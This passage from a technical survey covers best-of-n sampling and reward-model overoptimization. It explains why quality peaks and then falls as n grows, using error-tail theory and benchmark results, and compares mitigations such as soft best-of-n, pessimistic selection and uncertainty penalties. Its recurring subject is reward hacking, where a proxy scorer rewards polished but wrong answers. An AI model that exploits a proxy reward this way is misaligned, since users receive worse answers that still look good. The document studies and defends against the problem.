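The gold score is highest for the pothole, at n = 30,000, but most people would prefer the sponge, at n = 10. A single prompt is weak evidence about averages, and the gold scores here jump around more than averages over many prompts do. Still, the example shows that the gold model makes mistakes too, so gold reward can keep rising after people would say that quality has fallen. Gao and colleagues add that results from the synthetic setting might not carry over to real ones, partly because reward models tend to be correlated with one another.

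The gold labels were also more consistent than human labels. People often disagree on which answer is better in roughly a quarter of comparisons or more. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback, tested the effect of inconsistent labels by training reward models with 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the preferences reversed. At large n, best-of-n became harmful with 25% reversed, but not with 0% or 17.5%.

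Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. Their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and n went up to 12,500, or 8.4 nats. To imitate disagreement among human raters, they also trained proxies with 25% of the labels reversed. When they selected by the average score of five proxies, gold reward declined at large n with the noisy labels but not with the clean ones. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so raising n much further would have taken much more computing time.

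Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even without label noise, so noise isn't necessary for a decline, but it does seem to make the decline start at a smaller n. Gold reward may therefore peak at a smaller n with a reward model trained on real human preferences than with one trained on the same number of clean labels.

### Tests on mathematics and code

Problems with known answers let researchers measure quality without a gold model. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues introduced the GSM8K problems and trained reward models, which they called verifiers, to check solutions to them. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the 7,500 training problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. They labeled a solution correct if its final answer was right, and trained the verifier to predict the probability that a solution was correct.

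When the language model and the verifier each had 6 billion parameters, accuracy on new problems rose until n reached about 400 and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues used n = 100 for most of their tests because it gave most of the benefit while using a modest amount of compute. At that setting, the system slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that gave a single answer.

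Gao and colleagues' formula would lead to the same choice, although it was not designed for accuracy. If the gain peaks at n = 400, where the KL divergence is 5.0 nats, best-of-100 would provide 98% of the maximum gain. Quadrupling the number of answers to 400 would add only the last 2%.

Cobbe and colleagues also chose the final answer by a vote among the highest-scoring solutions. Voting among the top 3 to 5 worked best with 100 solutions, and voting among about the top 30 worked best with 3,200. At both values of n, a small group of top-scoring solutions was a more reliable guide than the single highest-scoring one.

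With other verifiers, performance has started to fall at smaller n. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) tested verifiers on two sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems, with n from 2 to 128. Performance with several of the verifiers was falling at the upper end of that range.

Gui and colleagues reported more encouraging results for newer reward models. On GSM8K and a set of 500 harder competition problems, they found no statistically clear decline up to n = 256 when the reward models saw both question and answer. The exceptions were in programming, where one reward model did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. These results don't rule out a peak beyond n = 256, such as the one Cobbe and colleagues found at 400.

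### How the peak grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues studied this in 2026 with much larger models. The gold scores came from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

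This peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. With noiseless labels, the fit had an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, 0.989 for the middle one and 0.972 for the largest. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, the same formula still fit well, with an R² of 0.951 for the smallest proxy and 0.963 for the middle one.

Growth in line with √(log M) is slow. Going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about three quarters as much as going from 600 to 1,200, but takes 250 times as many new comparisons.

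For the smallest proxy, √(log M) and log M fit the data about equally well. With noiseless labels, R² was 0.992 for √(log M) and 0.990 for log M. With noisy labels, it was 0.951 for √(log M) and 0.954 for log M. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fit significantly better. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is nearly linear in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, deviating from a straight line by at most about 4% of the total rise.

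The choice between √(log M) and log M matters little in practice. With 30 million comparisons, 100 times as many as in the largest dataset, √(log M) predicts a further rise 59% as large as the one already measured, and log M predicts one 74% as large. Much faster growth is easier to rule out. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a linear fit in √M had an R² of only 0.80, and a linear fit in M only 0.57.

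Aouad and colleagues derived the √(log M) formula from a simple model in which the answers have independent, normally distributed gold rewards. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the data contain information about roughly 2pM relevant answers at most. Every other answer looks average to the selector. Even a perfect use of the data therefore can't do better than the best of about 2pM random draws, which is worth about σ√(2·log(2pM)). Combined with the σ√(2·KL) ceiling, this gives

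gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2pM)).

Raising n relaxes only the KL limit. Once KL exceeds log(1 + 2pM), sampling more answers cannot raise the ceiling, and raising it further requires more comparisons. The two limits are equal when n is about 2.7 × (1 + 2pM), so the largest useful n grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is relevant to a given prompt. The limits then meet at an n of about 170 with 30,000 comparisons, and about 1,600 with 300,000. This value of p is invented, and nobody knows the value for a real reward model. Since p represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others, the theory can't give an actual n without measurements.

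The useful n may also grow more slowly than this. To show that the ceiling is nearly reachable, Aouad and colleagues constructed a dataset that compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals their full ranking. When KL is not the limit, choosing from those answers gains about σ√(2·log(p√(2M))), and the useful n then grows in proportion to √M. Across the two cases, 100 times as many comparisons would justify raising n by a factor of 10 to 100.

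The experiment tested the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs, so this advice about n rests on the theory. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts. The researchers also used gold scores to find the best n for each proxy. A developer without such scores would need labelled answers to find it.

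The theory explains why gold reward might plateau but not why it would fall. Its ideal proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons. With that proxy, the average gain in gold reward equals the average gain in proxy score, so stronger selection may stop helping but cannot lower average quality. The falls that Gao and colleagues measured must come from differences between trained reward models and this ideal.

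## Why do some curves keep rising while others flatten or fall?

At large n, best-of-n almost always returns one of the few highest-scoring answers, so the curve's shape depends on how good those answers are. If quality keeps rising with score even among the highest-scoring answers, the curve keeps rising. If the top-scoring answers are no better than those just below them, the curve flattens, and if they are worse, it falls. Ordinary random noise in the scores only makes the gain smaller, while a fall requires something like rare but enormous errors, or larger errors on bad answers than on good ones.

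### Ordinary noise shrinks the gain

Suppose an answer's score is its real quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Then

real gain = score gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

The formula holds because the average quality of answers with a given score is a linear function of the score. The slope is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. Since the noise is independent of quality, the covariance is Var(quality) and the variance of the score is Var(quality) + Var(noise).

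If the noise has three times the variance of quality, the ratio of quality variance to score variance is 1/4, and the scores have a standard deviation of 2σ. Best-of-16 then raises the score by 2 × 1.77σ, or 3.54σ, and real quality by a quarter of that, 0.88σ. A perfect selector would raise quality by 1.77σ. In general, the real gain is the perfect selector's gain times the correlation between score and quality, which is 0.5 in this example.

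Because this selector halves the gain at every n, reaching a given quality takes many more answers. A real gain of 1σ takes 27 answers instead of 4, and a gain of 2σ takes about 18,000 instead of 27.

The curve keeps rising however noisy the scores are, as long as the noise follows a bell curve. Quality itself need not follow one. Gui and colleagues show that the slope of average quality against score equals the variance of quality among answers with that score, divided by the variance of the noise. This ratio cannot be negative, so such noise cannot explain the falling gold rewards that Gao and colleagues measured.

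### Real quality by score rank

Let Q(u) be the average real quality of answers at rank u, where u is again the share of the model's answers that score lower. Since the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the average quality of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues used this representation in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) to study when real quality falls, and Gui and colleagues built on it in 2026. The curve Q contains everything about the selector that affects best-of-n.

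One more answer changes the result only if it outscores the current best. Quality then changes by the difference in Q between the old winner's rank and the new one's. The old winner is below a given rank u with probability uⁿ, and the new answer is above it with probability 1 − u. Adding up the changes in Q over all ranks gives

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1). The effect of adding a hundredth answer therefore depends mostly on whether quality is rising or falling around the 99th percentile of scores. More generally, the effect of adding one more answer to n depends mostly on how quality changes within roughly the top 1/n of ranks. The weight is never negative, so V can fall only if Q falls somewhere.

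A small defect among the top-scoring answers can make a curve fall. For example, quality might equal the score rank u for the lower 99% of answers but be 0 for the top 1%.

| n | Average quality of best-of-n |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 256 | 0.08 |

Best-of-100 with this selector is worse than a single draw, even though the selector orders 98% of random pairs correctly, which would be an excellent benchmark result. Quality peaks near n = 10 because a set of ten answers already has a 10% chance of including a worthless one, and an eleventh good answer would add very little.

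Khalaf and colleagues list four possible patterns as n grows. Quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Their claim that the curve turns at most once for any bounded measure of quality is too strong. Suppose quality is 0 in the bottom half of ranks, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th and 1 above that. Average quality is then 0.49 at n = 1, 0.90 at n = 10, 0.06 at n = 500 and almost 1 at n = 100,000, so the curve turns twice.

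Gui and colleagues prove that V has no more turns than Q. If Q rises and then falls, V has at most one peak, so it is safe to stop at the first n where another answer does not help. When Q is averaged over many prompts, it can have several turns even if each prompt's Q has only one, because quality may peak early on easy prompts and late on hard ones.

Khalaf and colleagues also produced falling curves in experiments. In one, a model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 answers to a single prompt. The researchers made the proxy score match the true reward except among the top-scoring few percent of answers, where they reversed the relationship. True reward rose with n and then fell. The same happened in some runs with trained proxies of 44 million parameters, so the decline doesn't require a deliberately planted defect.

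### Three kinds of independent error

If the score is quality plus an independent error, the shape of Q at the top depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose half the answers are correct, with quality 1, and the rest are wrong, with quality 0. A score of s then comes from either a correct answer with error s − 1 or a wrong answer with error s. The odds that the answer is correct equal the error density at s − 1 divided by the error density at s.

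The table compares a Gaussian error, a Laplace error (which has exponential tails) and an error from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tails follow a power law. All three have a scale parameter of 1.

| Score | Correct with Gaussian error | Correct with Laplace error | Correct with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
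| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

When the errors in the scores are Gaussian, an error of 5 is far rarer than an error of 4, so a score of 5 is strong evidence of a correct answer. Best-of-n therefore keeps improving as n grows and slowly approaches the highest possible quality. On right-or-wrong tasks, the chance that it selects a wrong answer falls more slowly than any negative power of n.

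When the scoring error follows a Laplace distribution, an error one unit larger is always rarer by the same factor, here e. Any score above 1 therefore raises the odds of a correct answer by that factor, from 1:1 to about 2.7:1, so the pass rate levels off at 73%. A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers also produces a plateau, because its approval multiplies the odds by a constant.

With heavy-tailed error, an error of 30 is almost as common as an error of 29. An extreme score therefore contains almost no information about quality, and the quality of best-of-n outputs falls back to the average of a single draw. In this example, quality peaks at n = 11. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 with one degree of freedom, where tails are heavier, and 22 to 24 with five degrees of freedom. Changing the scale of the error from 1 to 3 barely changed the best n, although it affects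 the height of the peak.

Gui and colleagues prove the same three outcomes for any bounded measure of quality. They also show that if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace errors, Q never falls, whatever the distribution of quality. For any other error, Q falls somewhere for at least one two-valued measure of quality.

Their simulations show that a fall can take a long time to appear. They used nine types of error and six levels of correlation between score and quality, with n up to 512. Quality fell clearly in all 24 settings where the error followed a t-distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

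A higher correlation delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best n from 12 to 32 and reduced the loss between the best n and n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality.

Kwa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 for a selector that accepts any answer scoring above a threshold. If the score's error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed, and quality has a much lighter tail, the average quality of the accepted answers returns to the unselected average as the threshold rises. Bounded quality always meets the condition on quality's tail. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. Gui and colleagues' Gaussian case differs only in that quality is bounded, so its average approaches a maximum.

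### Larger errors on bad answers

Even Gaussian errors can make quality fall if their spread depends on the answer. Gui and colleagues prove that, as n grows, best-of-n converges to the quality level with the largest error spread. If the spread is largest for the worst answers, best-of-n ends up choosing those answers.

This happens because the density of a Gaussian error of size t falls like e^(−t²/(2s²)), where s is the spread of the error. At very high scores, t² is so large that a slightly larger s matters more than any advantage in quality.

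In their simulations, the spread of the selector's errors was about seven times as large on the worst answers as on the best. With an overall correlation of 0.5, quality peaked at n = 4 and dropped 1.94 standard deviations from that peak by n = 512. The best possible answer was only 1.73 standard deviations above average, so best-of-512 was worse than choosing at random. With a correlation of 0.8, the selector ordered 83% of pairs correctly, but quality peaked at n = 32 and then dropped by 0.60 standard deviations. When the errors were largest on the best answers instead, quality kept rising through n = 512 at every correlation.

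Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is correct on average at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Answers within one standard deviation of average have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored without error. As n grows, the highest scores come almost entirely from answers in the noisy middle group. Kwa and colleagues say the average quality of the selected answer approaches 0, the same as without selection. It actually approaches 1, because better answers within that group need smaller errors to reach the same score. The example still supports their main point, because it shows that unbiased, light-tailed errors can cap the gain at one standard deviation, whereas such errors would let it grow without limit if they were independent of quality.

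Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence between error and quality also explains why gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The reward model Starling-7B gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, which makes heavy-tailed errors a less likely cause. But they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

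### The best correct answer against the best wrong one

On tasks with right and wrong answers, best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, by researchers at the Japanese technology company NEC, analyses this contest. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean μc and spread σc, and those of wrong answers one with mean μw and spread σw. At large n, the two highest scores are roughly

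best correct score ≈ μc + σc√(2 log n)

best wrong score ≈ μw + σw√(2 log n).

The means matter most at small n, but the spreads are multiplied by √(2 log n), so they eventually matter more. This gives the same four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues list.

| | Correct answers have the wider spread | Wrong answers have the wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers have the higher mean | Pass rate rises | Pass rate rises, then falls |
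| Wrong answers have the higher mean | Pass rate falls, then rises | Pass rate falls |

In the case where the pass rate rises and then falls, setting the two estimates equal gives √(2 log n) = (μc − μw)/(σw − σc), which leads to the turning-point formula given earlier:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

In the earlier example, with a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.3, n* is about 260.

The paper describes n* as only a rough scale, and the exact best n can be far from it. The next table gives the pass rate when half of the answers are correct, correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a spread of 1, and wrong answers have a mean score of 0 and a spread of 1.3.

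| n | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 16 | 71% |
| 64 | 69% |
| 256 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 4,000 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 43% |

The pass rate peaks at around n = 16, far below 260, and drops below that of a single answer only after more than 3,000 answers. The formula uses only the gap between the means and the gap between the spreads, but the true peak also depends on the size of the spreads and the share of correct answers. In the NEC simulations n* was close to the best n, but this example shows that it isn't reliable in general.

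When correct answers' scores have both a higher mean and a wider spread than wrong answers' scores, the pass rate on a single problem approaches 100% as n grows, but much more slowly than with a perfect checker, where the miss rate falls exponentially. The main factor in the miss rate is n^(−((σc/σw)² − 1)), where σc and σw are the spreads of the correct and wrong answers' scores. If σc is 10% larger than σw, the exponent is −0.21, so generating 100 times as many answers reduces this factor only 2.6-fold.

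The tails of the score distributions can matter more than their means and spreads. If wrong answers have a heavier upper tail, the pass rate falls to zero as n grows, even when correct answers score higher on average. Gui and colleagues rank the heaviest tail as most important, followed by the largest spread and then the quality of the answers.

The NEC researchers tested how often wrong answers have the advantage at large n. They scored the pools of 10,000 answers that Brown and colleagues had published for 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean score but wrong answers had the wider spread. If the bell-curve theory is right, the pass rate should eventually fall in all of these cases.

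Yet average accuracy rose by 2.8 to 6.0 percentage points between n = 32 and n = 8,192 with each of the four reward models that have full results. Accuracy fell on the problems that the researchers classed as reward hacking, dropping from 16% to 5% over the same range with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

In many of the other cases, the fall may come after n = 8,192. The spread is also a poor guide to the upper tail when the scores are lopsided. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct's wrong answers on GSM8K, all six reward models produced a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Very low scores widen the spread, but best-of-n never picks those answers. On another set of problems, only 41% of the Skywork model's score distributions for correct answers, and 9% of those for wrong answers, passed a test of fit to a normal distribution.

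### Failures in 65 combinations of task and reward model

Gui and colleagues looked for falling curves in PPE, a public 2024 benchmark for reward models. It has 32 answers per prompt from four language models, on tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Thirteen reward models scored the answers to all five tasks. For each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the researchers compared the pass rate of the four highest-scoring answers with that of all 32.

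The top four were worse than average in only six combinations, all on the programming task, MBPP+.

| Reward model | Pairs ordered correctly | Top four minus average | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
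| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus had a statistically clear peak followed by a fall. Most of the others were harmful from n = 2 onwards.

These reward models were also close to chance, or worse, at ranking ordinary pairs of programs, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem, unlike in the invented example where only the top 1% was bad. Across all 65 combinations, pairwise accuracy and the quality of the top four predicted about equally well where a smaller n would help, while the spread of the highest scores predicted it worse than chance. The distribution of scores alone doesn't show whether the top answers are correct. Starling's scores, for example, looked roughly normal in Kwa and colleagues' test on chat text.

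The wrong programs with the highest scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and were more likely to be valid code, describe the function in a comment and include an explanation outside the code. These features may not have caused the high scores.

The result also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The four programs Eurus ranked highest were 13.0 points better than average when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote them, but 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models in the table also helped with some language models and hurt with others. A value of n that is safe for one language model may therefore make results worse for another on the same task.

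The audit tested thirteen reward models, all at least two years old, and stopped at 32 answers, so it could not detect falls at larger n. It is better evidence that falls at small n were rare and concentrated in programming than that current reward models are safe at any n.

### When the reward model could not see the question

Gui and colleagues also tested what happens when a reward model isn't given the question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500, and four reward models scored the same answers with and without the question.

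When the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored answers without the question, the pass rate peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6.0 points at n = 256. With the question, it peaked at n = 64 and had no clear decline. Removing the question took the top 1% of answers by score from 5.4 points better than average to 3.1 points worse. The top answers without the question were also less likely to contain a marked final answer. They tended to be shorter than other answers, so a preference for long answers doesn't explain the failure.

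Some or all of the original failure may have come from an unusual input format rather than from the missing question. To remove the question, the researchers had put the answer where the user's message normally goes in the reward model's input. When they kept the usual format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", the best n was 96 and the later drop of 0.8 points was within the margin of error. Pairing each answer with the wrong question also produced no clear decline.

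Without the question, none of the other three reward models had a clear decline, and on GSM8K none of the four did. Removing information from a selector makes it less accurate, but that alone does not make its highest-scoring answers worse than average.

### Why a rising curve may still fall later

Results from a pool of answers can show that quality rises with n up to the size of the pool, but not that it keeps rising at larger n. Two selectors that differ only in the top share δ of ranks can give different best-of-n results only if at least one of the n answers falls in that share. This has probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is at most nδ, so the selectors' average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs by at most nδ.

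If δ is 1 in 100,000, as in the earlier example of rare overrated answers, the two selectors' curves differ by less than 0.3 percentage points up to n = 256. At n = 1,000,000, the selected answer almost always comes from the top share, so a selector whose top answers are only average loses nearly all of its gain.

Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can rule out a later fall. They show that mixing even a very small share δ of heavy-tailed errors with Gaussian ones eventually returns bounded quality to the average. But for any pool size, we can choose δ small enough to hide the difference from purely Gaussian errors. Halving δ roughly doubles the n up to which the heavy-tailed errors are guaranteed to stay hidden.

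Testing more prompts makes the measured part of the curve more precise but doesn't extend it to larger n. With 256 answers per prompt, the highest-scoring one ranks at roughly the top 1 in 256, and there is no way to tell whether it belongs to the top 1 in 1,000.

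## Can a different selection rule keep the gains at large n?

Other selection rules can keep most of the gain at large n, mainly when the selector is weak. When the selector is accurate, they add little, and some do worse than plain best-of-n. On right-or-wrong tasks, best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well as the most thoroughly tested alternative.

Best-of-n makes the top-ranked answers about n times as likely as they are under the reference policy, so a larger n also makes badly overrated answers more likely. Some other selection rules limit this increase no matter how large n gets. Others lower the scores of doubtful answers and then pick the highest-scoring one as usual.

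### Soft best-of-n

*Soft best-of-n* draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/λ). When the temperature λ is near zero, it almost always picks the top-scoring answer, as best-of-n does. Raising λ makes the score matter less, until the choice is almost uniform.

The four answers about the sky had scores of −0.8, 0.3, 1.1 and 1.9. At a temperature of 0.5, soft best-of-n returns D 80% of the time and C, the panel's favourite, 16% of the time. The expected panel mark is 7.09, slightly above best-of-4's 7. At a temperature of 1, the expected mark drops to 6.91 because the rule picks the two weakest answers too often.

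If λ stays fixed while n grows, the output distribution approaches an exponential tilt of the reference policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the output distribution and this tilt is at most log(1 + v/n), where v is the variance of e^(score/λ) divided by its squared mean. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s and λ is s/2, the gain in score levels off at 2s. At that limit, the KL divergence from the reference policy is 2 nats, about the same as for best-of-19. By n = 500, the output distribution is within about 0.1 nats of the limit.

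Khalaf and colleagues compared soft best-of-n with plain best-of-n in their experiment with a planted defect. When the defect covered the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from n = 50 onwards. They also tested trained reward models on 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers to each. At the best temperature, soft best-of-n reached the peak of the plain best-of-n curve and did not fall at larger n. If a reward model was harmful at every n, the best setting was to ignore its scores.

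Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, tested a strong and a weak reward model on answers from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and used an AI judge to measure quality. With the weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and a higher temperature, which makes selection more random, reduced the fall. Their theory favours plain best-of-n when the scores are exact, because random selection can then only pass over better answers.

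### Finding the best setting with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm *HedgeTune* uses a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true quality scores to set n or the temperature. For best-of-n, it has three steps.

1. Replace each proxy score with its rank u, between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate the average quality Q(u) at each rank.
3. Find the n at which the derivative of best-of-n's average quality is zero, and round it to a whole number.

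The derivative is zero when

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

In the earlier example, where quality equals u except in the top 1%, which is worthless, the solution is n = 9.5, and best-of-9 and best-of-10 are equally good.

For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune uses ranks instead of raw scores. The temperature is right when, on average, rank and quality are uncorrelated within a set of candidates, with each candidate weighted by its chance of selection. If higher-ranked candidates are still better, a lower temperature will help.

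The derivative is zero at a minimum as well as a maximum, and a curve can have several peaks, so plotting the whole curve is safer than relying on a single solution. A setting chosen from an average over prompts can also be wrong for individual prompts.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of answers and returns the best. The number drawn is one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. When scores are ranks, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. True reward still falls if μ is too large, so μ needs tuning too.

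### Pessimistic selection

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes a selection rule whose worst-case performance does not decline as n grows. The rule has a caution parameter, β.

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(score − t, 0) equals β.
3. Go through the answers in turn, rejecting any that score below t and accepting each of the others with probability proportional to score − t.
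4. Return the first accepted answer.

The rule multiplies an answer's probability by about (score − t)/β, where t is a threshold. If scores have a maximum, this factor does too, and drawing more answers doesn't raise that maximum. A larger β lowers the threshold and spreads the choice over more answers.

Suppose a model produces only the four sky answers, equally often. With β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. C's score exceeds it by 0.6 and D's by 1.4, so at large n the rule returns C 30% of the time and D 70%, which gives an average panel mark of 7.3. Best-of-n would almost always return D, which has a mark of 7.

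For a fixed β and large enough n, expected true reward is guaranteed to stay above a certain level, but it can still fall toward that level.

Huang and colleagues drew about 20,000 answers to each question and tested both rules on samples from this pool. If the pessimistic rule accepted no answer, they returned the best-of-n answer. The table shows results for Mistral-7B on GSM8K at n = 8,192, as percentage changes from the accuracy of a single answer.

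| Reward model | Plain best-of-n | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With OASST, the smallest of the four reward models at 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while pessimistic selection kept improving. With ArmoRM, pessimistic selection gained about a sixth less than best-of-n did.

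The comparison favours pessimistic selection because Huang and colleagues used the best β for that rule but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. When they also chose a good n, the two rules performed similarly.

ArmoRM's scores on one GSM8K question may explain why caution was unnecessary with it. Huang and colleagues examined answers to that question from a different language model, and a correct answer scored higher than every wrong one, so best-of-n accuracy on the question approaches 100% as n grows.

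### Penalising uncertain scores

Another approach keeps best-of-n's final step but subtracts a penalty from scores that seem unreliable. In 2023, Coste and colleagues measured unreliability by disagreement among five reward models. They trained all five on the same data with different random seeds, then compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the average
- the lowest of the five
- the average minus a multiple of the variance

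With 44-million-parameter reward models, all three ensemble rules improved the gold reward by up to about 30% over a single model at n = 12,500. With a quarter of the training labels reversed, the improvement was up to about 75%. With these noisy labels, the gold reward declined at large n under the average, but the lowest score and the variance penalty prevented this. However, an ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share, which is a particular risk when they are trained on the same data.

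Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead penalise answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using the language model's own answers to GSM8K training questions and no quality labels. The network's prediction error is larger for unusual answers than for familiar ones, so they use it as the penalty.

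They tested the method on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with OASST as the reward model. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n up to 512, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

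On GSM8K, combining the reward model with the penalty beat plain best-of-n by 9.6 points at n = 512. If each method could use its best n, the advantage would be 3.3 points.

The penalty alone did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. In these tests, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than choosing the one OASST scored highest. This partly reflects how poorly OASST selected answers, especially on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks.

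Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place. On another question, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. A penalty like this could also reject an excellent but unusual answer, which matters more in creative work than in school mathematics.

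Larger networks predicted the reward model's representations better, but the resulting penalty gave slightly lower accuracy at n = 512, possibly because these networks also predicted unfamiliar answers well. Predicting the output of a randomly initialised network instead worked much worse. With the best weight on the penalty, accuracy at n = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when the target was the reward model's representation.

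### Is plain best-of-n suboptimal?

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can perform worse than necessary even with the best choice of n. In March 2026, Sriraman and Block judged it more favourably, using a different measure of success. Adam Block co-wrote both papers. Their results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

Huang and colleagues assume that every answer has a numerical true reward, and they aim to maximise the average true reward. They also assume that the reward model has a small root-mean-square error ε over the reference policy's outputs, which makes it accurate on typical answers but allows large errors on rare ones. If a reward model overrates one answer in 10,000 by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and makes no other errors, ε is only 0.001.

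In some cases, the loss from such errors grows like ε√n. A small n avoids them but may miss the best answers. Even when n is chosen to balance these two risks, best-of-n's worst-case loss is at least proportional to ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, while pessimistic selection achieves a loss proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, the loss is 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for pessimistic selection, ignoring constants.

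These are worst cases. If the reward model's error were below some small e on every answer, best-of-n would lose at most 2e compared with a perfect choice from the same candidates, for any n. The gap in the worst-case rates also disappears on right-or-wrong tasks. The ideal policy for these tasks raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, 1/p, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal. This may be why the two rules performed similarly after tuning in Huang and colleagues' benchmarks.

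Sriraman and Block aim to maximise the win rate instead. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misorders two random answers from the reference policy, counting ties as half an error. Like best-of-n, this measure depends only on the order of the scores. They prove that, under this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is within a logarithmic factor of the best worst-case result any selection rule can achieve.

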